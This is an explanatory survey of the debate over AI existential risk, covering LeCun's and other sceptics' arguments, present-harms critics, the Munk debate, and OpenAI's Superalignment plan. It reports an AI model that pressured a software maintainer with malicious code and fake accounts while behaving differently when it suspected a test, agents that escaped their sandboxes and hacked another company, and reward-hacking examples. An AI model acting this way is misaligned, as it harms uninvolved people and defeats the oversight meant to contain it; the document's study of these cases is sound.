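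*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a supporter's subtler version of the argument. A model is trained to continue text that people wrote, but when used it must continue its own text. If it writes one odd sentence, it may be in a situation that never came up in training, where it is more likely to write another. This was a reasonable worry about models that had only imitated text. Models now also train on their own attempts at problems, and they still earn the reward if they make a mistake but recover.

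### Orangutans, guardrails and jet engines

LeCun thought machines would not want to take over even if they became much cleverer than people. The desire to dominate, he said, belongs to social species with a hierarchy, such as humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves, because evolution built it into them. Orangutans, which live mostly alone, don't have it, though they are almost as clever as we are. And the most intelligent people usually aren't the ones who want to lead.

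LeCun's point about orangutans is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence brings ambition with it, but Hinton, Bengio and Carlsmith argued from instrumental subgoals instead. Stuart Russell had put that argument to LeCun in an online debate in 2019, with the example of a robot that resists being switched off because it has been told to fetch the coffee. LeCun answered that only very stupid engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. His case therefore depends more on whether the safeguards would work than on the point about orangutans.

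LeCun conceded to Fridman that language models "are not controllable". Fine-tuning trains them to behave well on the questions people usually ask, but there are so many other possible prompts that somebody can always find one that makes the model misbehave. He proposed replacing them with what he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would contain a world model, which predicts the results of each action it might take, and a cost function, which scores those results. The designers would add guardrails to the cost function, such as requirements to obey people and not hurt anyone. Before acting, the system would search for the plan with the best score, so by construction it could not choose one that broke the guardrails.

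LeCun's proposed system could still cause harm if its world model failed to predict the harm. Someone would also have to turn "must not hurt anyone" into a formula, and a system that searches many plans for the best score is the kind that finds loopholes, as the agent that put a bucket over its head did. LeCun thought writing guardrails would be easier than people feared because it resembles writing laws. Bengio used the same comparison to explain why guardrails fail, since companies obey the letter of the law and lobby to change it.

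LeCun did not expect to get the guardrails right first time. He said there would be no mathematical proof of safety and that systems would sometimes do unexpected things, which engineers would then correct. His favourite comparison was the jet engine, which he said became safe through decades of fine-tuning, as part of making a better engine, and not through the discovery of a general principle of safety. He likened worrying about superintelligence in 2023 to worrying about turbojets in 1930, before anyone had invented them. He expected AI to progress just as gradually, with machines as clever as a rat or a cat long before any as clever as a person, and said they would run in a data centre with an off switch. "If you realize it's not safe you just don't build it," he said, as TechSpot reported in June 2023.

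TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that the trial and error behind aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. But people were still alive to investigate each crash, which Yudkowsky thinks would not be the case after the worst kind of AI failure. "You just don't build it" would also work only if whoever discovers the danger can stop, and several company heads said in 2023 that they could not, because a rival would carry on.

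If somebody did build a rogue system, LeCun expected other AI systems to defeat it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He thought no developer would stay far enough ahead to prevent that, since ideas spread within months and people change employers. He thought the biggest danger by far was that a few companies would keep AI to themselves and so control what everyone reads, and this was his main reason for wanting powerful models to be open.

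### Mitchell, Chollet and Ng

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted that superintelligence would arrive in the foreseeable future, whereas LeCun thought it was only further off than people said. In a 2021 essay, "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", she argued that success at narrow tasks is not necessarily a step towards general intelligence, and that researchers fool themselves by using words such as "understand" to describe what programs do. She also thought that human intelligence cannot be separated from the body, emotions and goals.

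Mitchell's last point conflicts with LeCun's design, in which engineers build an intelligent machine and add the objectives they want. If Mitchell is right, a machine intelligent enough to conquer the world would not pursue a crude goal at everyone's expense, because it would understand what people meant. The usual reply, which a reader of a write-up of her debate with Bengio also made, is that the machine might understand what people meant and still pursue the crude goal.

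François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, thought people were measuring machine intelligence the wrong way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it already has. By this definition, a model trained on every exam paper can pass exams without being intelligent. His test, ARC, consists of small puzzles with coloured grids. The solver must infer each puzzle's unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Most people find the puzzles easy, but language models did very badly on them for five years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough, though not AGI, and has since issued harder tests.

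In a 2017 essay, Chollet also rejected I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, for reasons that don't depend on language models being unintelligent. He argued that a mind can do only as much as its surroundings allow, and that science already improves its own tools without explosive progress. The number of scientists had grown exponentially, he wrote, but progress had stayed roughly steady because each new discovery was harder to make.

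Andrew Ng mainly complained that the disaster scenarios were vague and that nobody had explained how they would happen. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter to his readers a week after the extinction statement, Ng (2023) wrote that he respected scientists who had signed it, and asked for a conversation about realistic risks. He then had one with Hinton, and they agreed that language models understand the world to some degree, which LeCun denied. So Ng did not base his doubts on the models being weak. He said that he could no more prove that AI would not kill everyone than that radio signals from Earth would not attract murderous aliens. He also thought AI would help against real threats of extinction, such as pandemics and asteroids.

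In late 2023 Ng tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave it a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and told it that people were the main cause of them. However he worded the request, GPT-4 never used the function and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign. Like Thorstad's later test of Russell's cancer example, this is weaker evidence about agents, because GPT-4 was choosing from a short list with one obviously monstrous option.

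### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the two sides debated before a sold-out audience in Toronto. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Von Wendt, who says he favours Bengio and Tegmark, compares the two sides' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023).

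Tegmark put the risk above 10% and argued that nobody could simply assume superintelligence would be safe or impossible. Bengio said superintelligence might come in 5 to 20 years. He also mentioned a 10 to 50% chance of superhuman AI, a range he had got from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt first took this for the risk of catastrophe, and Bengio corrected him.

The opponents gave incompatible reasons for voting no. LeCun agreed that superintelligence was possible and that a badly built one could be dangerous, but said engineers would make it docile and good people would have the better AI. Mitchell said AI would remain below human level for a long time and had no will of its own. She called the danger science fiction and said, in both her opening and closing statements, that even talking about it distracted from bias and misinformation. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI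 debate*, objected that by this logic climate change is a distraction from obesity. The objection is fair against the claim that nobody should discuss extinction, but not against the narrower complaint that it was getting too much attention.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers held the second vote by email. They first announced a result of 61% for and 39% against, then corrected this to 64% and 36%. LeCun and Mitchell won by the usual rule, because opinion had moved towards them.

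Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But the votes show only the net change, and many more people may have switched in both directions. Some of the shift may also come from who answered the email. One can conclude little more than that an audience which claimed to be open-minded ended up nearly where it began, with a large majority worried.

### How the predictions have turned out

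The sceptics' claims about what language models could not do have held up poorly. LeCun said in 2024 that these models "certainly can't plan". In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how an Anthropic model, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for a new model in November 2026. Agents still fail at more than half of these projects, but completing the others requires planning.

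Mathematics is an even harder test of the argument about errors, because one false step ruins a proof. If each word had a 1% chance of an irreparable error, a 10,000-word proof would almost certainly be wrong. Yet in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one model, which solved or advanced 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers included computer-checkable proof code. A model can use a proof checker to find its errors and try again, so (1 − *e*)ⁿ does not describe how it works.

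LeCun correctly predicted that chatbots would soon think before answering and spend longer on hard problems, but he was wrong that this needed a completely different design. Developers trained language models to write out long chains of reasoning first, and since each extra word involves more computation, a model can use more of it on a hard problem. Earlier, in a debate that The Decoder reported, the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown had pointed to models solving Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun answered that they still did not understand physical reality. Success in mathematics and programming doesn't test that claim, but it does make the claim matter less, because an AI that can break into computers and persuade people could do a great deal of harm without being able to do physical chores.

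Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion has lost some support too. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR calculated that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. AI now does much of the research, although METR's figure alone doesn't show how much of the speed-up AI caused.

None of this proves that a catastrophe will follow, and the evidence favours LeCun on one point, his prediction that no developer would stay far ahead for long. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best public one, though the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. But so far AI has improved in steps, and its failures have been small enough to study.

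LeCun and Mitchell nevertheless did not expect failures of that kind. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unconnected person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often called such an attack harmful.

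This is a problem for the view that a clever enough machine would do what people really want, because the model could evidently identify what was wrong with the attack. The attack also didn't require a drive to dominate, only a task to finish. Newer versions attacked less, which fits LeCun's expectation that engineers would correct mistakes over time. But they also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be limited to situations they recognise as tests.

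### LeCun after Meta

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Smith (2025) reported that he was already discussing a deal with investors that would value the company at about $3.5 billion. The Paris-based company builds world models, which he thinks language models lack, and had raised more than $1 billion by April 2026. Brown University (2026) quotes him telling an audience there that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on language models reaching human-level intelligence, an idea he called "complete BS". Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he made the same case at a conference that July.

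LeCun has not changed his view of the danger. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, he said he had "zero concerns" about such incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He thought the agents did exactly what people had asked, and escaped because their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He blamed the warnings on effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI risk, and accused its followers of paranoia (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

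The criticism of the sandboxes is sound, and Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar one that week. The British test also ran with internet access on and some safeguards off. But nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack another company. If an agent does so because it was told to finish some other task, the sandbox was the only protection, and a more capable agent will be harder to contain. The charge of paranoia doesn't rebut Hinton's and Bengio's arguments. LeCun runs a company whose value depends on language models being a dead end.

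In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he again called an AI takeover science fiction. According to the Korean outlet iNews24, he argued that AI develops gradually in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear, and that, with proper standards, building AI is safer than building jets. He also said that language models could be fine-tuned not to give dangerous answers, although in 2024 he had argued that somebody could always find a way round such training.

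In Seoul, LeCun said that today's AI only replays knowledge that people have already gathered, "except" in mathematics and software. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so his exception includes the work that Christiano expects AI to take over. If AMI Labs succeeds, its machines will understand the physical world, remember and plan, and LeCun will no longer be able to say that AI is too limited to be dangerous. Unlike Bengio's Scientist AI, those machines will pursue goals, so their safety would depend on the guardrails.

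## Researchers who put present harms first

Unlike LeCun and his allies, who argued about what AI would become, other critics focused on its present effects. They thought talk of extinction drew attention, money and lawmaking away from people AI was already harming, and flattered the companies by making their products sound far more powerful than they were.

### Two replies to the pause letter

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that compared language models to parrots because the models string words together without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter on 31 March 2023 in "Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots". Gebru and Mitchell had worked on AI ethics at Google. Google dismissed Gebru in 2020 after she refused to withdraw the paper,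 though the company said she had resigned.

The four said the letter ignored three harms: companies exploited workers and took other people's data to build their products, synthetic text and images were spreading prejudice and polluting public information, and a few people were gaining too much power. The charge is slightly unfair, since the letter proposed watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, and the four welcomed that proposal.

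They also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds". People who think of a program as a mind may blame the program for what it does rather than the company that built it. Gebru and colleagues wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them accountable for what their systems produce. They thought the people most affected should help decide, including migrants under surveillance at borders, artists whose work the companies had used, and workers traumatised by filtering violent text. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

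Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published their own critique, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, on AI Snake Oil the same week. They agreed with the letter that misinformation, the effect on work, and safety were three of the main problems, but thought it focused on the wrong version of each.

The letter warned of a flood of deliberate propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that propagandists had always had more trouble getting people to see false stories than writing them. They worried more about careless use of AI, as when the technology site CNET drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies long before it abolished all jobs, and noted that people who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an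 hour. They also pointed out that hackers could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential details. Once companies connected such models to email and other software, an attacker might use the models to shut down systems or spread a worm across the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of what it attacks. They feared it would give companies an excuse to keep their models secret. They also doubted that anyone could contain the technology, because a GPT-3-class model already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate each application under product safety and consumer protection law.

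Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about security has held up better than their suggestion that loss of control was science fiction. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell worked when she signed the reply to the pause letter. The break-in was the kind of security failure Narayanan and Kapoor wanted people to work on, but it was also a small loss of control.

### Whittaker and *Nature*

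Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had organised Google staff against a military drone contract. She says Google forced her out in 2019, while the company says she chose to leave. In May 2023, in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She complained that he had not supported her, Gebru or Mitchell when they took risks to criticise Google from inside. She also thought the press had ignored women, particularly Black women, who had raised concrete concerns years earlier, and had listened only once a "godfather" spoke.

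Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied that present harms can well be existential for people without Hinton's money and standing. Hinton was talking about the survival of the species, while Whittaker was talking about the survival of particular people, whose lives a wrongful arrest or a lost benefit can ruin.

Her complaint about Hinton's conduct may be fair, but it does not affect his argument. She also said there was no evidence that these models had a spark of consciousness, and that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious, and he thought a more intelligent machine would talk people out of unplugging it.

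In June the editors of *Nature* made the same objection under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors argued that stories about an all-powerful machine attract investment, weaken the case for regulation and encourage countries to race to build one, and that they let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

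### False, or the wrong priority?

Some of these critics thought the danger was not real. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote of an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity" in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science". Whittaker called the threat "largely kind of made up".

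In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan described "valid long-term concerns" that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". On the day of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies mainly to those who dismissed the danger. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a technology that might kill everyone, he suggests a very crude limit of about one in 10 million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. Even LeCun's upper figure of 0.01% is a thousand times higher. *Nature*'s editors could not have been certain enough to call the warnings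 "fearmongering". But nobody can estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to show that it meets such a standard.

Price's rule covers when to take a danger seriously, but not how much to spend on it, so it is a weaker answer to Narayanan. Yet even a 1% chance that AI kills eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and anyone who accepts that chance has to explain why other problems should come first. One possible reason is that nobody knows how to reduce the risk. Blake Richards and colleagues made a version of this argument in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, writing that the unknowns multiply so fast further into the future that planning becomes impractical. That was more persuasive when most people thought the danger was decades away than it is now that Christiano gives a 15% chance of losing control within three years.

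### The TESCREAL paper

TIME reports that Gebru's own organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), studies the industry's poorly paid workers, while she also researches the beliefs of people trying to build AGI. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on those beliefs, for which they used the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for:

- transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human beings;
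- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space;
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
- rationalism, here the community that Yudkowsky founded;
- effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources;
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out Gebru and Torres's argument, which traces all these movements, through transhumanism, to twentieth-century eugenicists who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They argue that the movements still share many members, a preoccupation with IQ, discriminatory attitudes, and an almost religious expectation of paradise or doom. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have given the movements tens of billions of dollars. The promise of utopia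 and the fear of extinction both make AGI seem all-important, and companies that build it can call themselves safety organisations while avoiding responsibility for the harm they do.

The paper also makes an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers test a product by checking that it does what it is for. Nobody can write down everything that a system meant to do everything should and should not do, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems for defined purposes. Many people who fear extinction worry about the same gap in testing. Margaret Mitchell and 15 co-authors later argued against AGI as the field's goal on more practical grounds, for example that the term creates an illusion of consensus about what researchers are trying to achieve (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025, *Stop treating 'AGI'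 as the north-star goal of AI research*).

Critics of the TESCREAL label mainly object that it turns several separate beliefs into one ideology. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay aimed mostly at Torres's wider writing, grants that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they seldom notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect it to shape the whole future. But many people fear AI without wanting to enhance humanity or settle space. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years doesn't need a theory about trillions of future people to object to it.

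In May 2023, after Bengio wrote about rogue AI and cited Bostrom, Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle (People of Color in Tech, *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists*, 2023). But Bengio was worried about his grandson, and his essay also called for less inequality. Where an idea comes from also doesn't settle whether it is true. Gebru and Torres are more convincing about why rich people fund AGI than about whether it is dangerous.

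### Testing the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

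The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

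The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. The researchers adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
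| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

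The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate risks was a fall of 0.42 points in the impact people assigned to those risks, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Judging by its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, that experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. So the headlines may have distracted people very slightly, but a large effect is unlikely.

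In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of both about the same. Extinction would matter more than biased hiring, so some participants may have imagined something milder than extinction when they rated existential harms.

These experiments cannot show effects on funding or lawmaking, which were most of what the critics worried about. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two projects, and a parliament has limited time for bills. Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for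 governing AI can obscure documented harms.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that concern about existential risk had distracted institutions from present harms, and found few. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed the one about catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, and public interest in the subject held steady or grew. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a better explanation for that than fear of extinction. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, though anyone can check the laws the paper cites.

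Steady funding is an imperfect test, however, because interest in almost every question about AI grew after ChatGPT, and work on present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nobody can know whether it would have. Much of the money for work on existential risk came from donors such as Open Philanthropy, who might otherwise have spent it on preventing pandemics rather than on fighting discrimination by algorithms.

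Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the same accusation in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He argues that cigarette makers in the 1950s avoided regulation by calling for more research, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. Swoboda and colleagues think this would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened lawmakers may regulate more. In practice, OpenAI resisted rules on both present and future harms, so people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction often faced the same lobbyists.

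### Common causes and slow catastrophes

Many researchers concerned about existential risk replied that society can deal with both that risk and present harms. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and pointed out that one problem can worsen the other. If addictive algorithms damage people's mental health, for example, they will cope less well with every other threat.

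Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped to word the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, went further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), arguing that present and future harms have the same causes. One cause is that developers cannot reliably make a system do what they intend. One health system wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm measured need by past spending. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes failed in the same way.

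The other cause is pressure to deploy systems quickly, with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to save effort and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects.

Brauner and Chan's argument works well for biased or careless systems, but less well for surveillance and exploited labour. A camera network that tracks migrants may do exactly what its owners want, and better alignment would only make it more effective. They acknowledge that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

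Other researchers have asked whether present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing kinds of AI might worsen other threats to humanity, without any superintelligence. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed the idea in "Two Types of AI Existential Risk", which first appeared in 2024. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, insecure software, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption reinforce one another and gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

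If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing present harms also reduces existential risk, and much of the dispute over priorities disappears. Her account is close to what some alignment researchers already believed, since Christiano's estimate for a ruined future also covered cases with neither a takeover nor mass death. The accumulative account has difficulty showing that the damage would be permanent, because societies have often recovered from corruption, propaganda and economic collapse. It has to explain why AI would prevent recovery, and automated surveillance that made revolt impossible is one possible explanation. If a sudden takeover is the greater danger, fixing present harms would do little to stop it.

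### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their criticism of the pause letter into a general theory in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, even if the models improve quickly, because hospitals, banks and other organisations have to learn to use it safely. That would give people time to notice problems and adapt.

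These researchers think people can control even very capable systems by ordinary means, such as limiting what the systems can access and monitoring what they do. They want societies to become more resilient, for instance by fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because that would concentrate power. They regard estimates of extinction risk as too unreliable to guide policy.

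In November 2025 they published a list of points of agreement with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who expected superintelligence much sooner. Both sides accepted that alignment was unsolved and that a strong enough AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. That narrows the dispute with the concerned researchers to how soon such a system will come and whether ordinary controls will hold until then.

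Slow adoption doesn't protect people from AI systems that can do harm before anyone adopts them. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and Hugging Face had not chosen to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor could blame the poorly secured sandboxes, as LeCun did, but OpenAI knew about access limits and still got them wrong.

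## Safety teams inside the companies, 2023 to 2024

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after its leaders signed the extinction statement, OpenAI set up a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to align superintelligence. Over the next ten months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks, which are rules for what precautions to take when a model has certain dangerous abilities.

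### The Superalignment plan

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike wrote that training on human ratings would stop working once AI became much smarter than the people rating it. They thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and admitted that OpenAI had no way to control it. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems.

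They did not expect people to do most of the work. The team would build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person. It would then run this system on a vast amount of computing power and use it to align more capable ones. Since everything depended on whether people could trust the first system, the plan was mostly about checking it:

1. *Training.* Other AI systems would help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone. The team would also study how a model applies what it has learned to tasks that nobody can supervise.
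2. *Validation.* Automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. *Stress testing.* The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

The stress test is the most convincing of these checks because the researchers know what their methods ought to find. But flaws that a model developed by accident might be harder to detect than flaws that researchers put there on purpose.

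Yudkowsky had already criticized the idea of having a future AI do alignment research, because it seems to require an AI that is already aligned. The best answer is that a human-level system should be far easier to check than a superintelligence. That is reasonable if people can tell good alignment research from bad. In 2023 the leading researchers could not agree on what would work, so a plausible but mistaken proposal from an AI might have been hard to spot.

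Sutskever and Leike would count the problem as solved only when the evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both left. In November 2026, with eight months of the four years left, Christiano still saw no method likely to work.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem, spread over four years. The promise covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so that amount would become a smaller share of its total as it secured more. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its supply every year, it would have 800 units by July 2026, and the 20 it had promised would be 2.5% of them.

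OpenAI also never told the team how it would count the 20%. According to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the company might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and nearly all of it in the fourth.

Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount. It had an ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. Another said the team had been short from the start. All of them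 spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In April 2026, according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team got about 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

In July 2024, several US senators wrote to ask OpenAI whether it would honour its computing pledge and, if not, what percentage it was actually devoting to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% to safety-related research "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Because he answered yes, he did not have to give the actual percentage. OpenAI also told the senators that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team.

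The original announcement partly supports this, since Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected many teams to contribute. But they promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety, a term that also covers teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI could still technically keep its promise by using most of the 20% before July 2027. Still, the refusals show that the promise did not entitle the team to chips when it asked for them.

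### Weak supervisors and strong students

The team's best-known experiment appeared in December 2023. Researchers cannot yet watch people supervise a superintelligence, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute, in which a weak AI model supervises a stronger one:

1. They trained a small model on the correct answers to a task. This was the weak supervisor. It then labelled new examples, and got some of them wrong.
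2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. They trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find the best it could do. This was the ceiling.

They then measured how much of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had covered, which they called the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

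Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 50%, of the gap. A student that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would recover nothing.

There is good reason to hope for more than that, because the large model has already learned a great deal from its training text. The labels only have to indicate which task people want done, rather than teach the model how to do it. The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

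| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% where the gap between models was widest |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size |
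| Predicting which chatbot answer people will prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training on chatbot conversations, which added 10 to 20 points |

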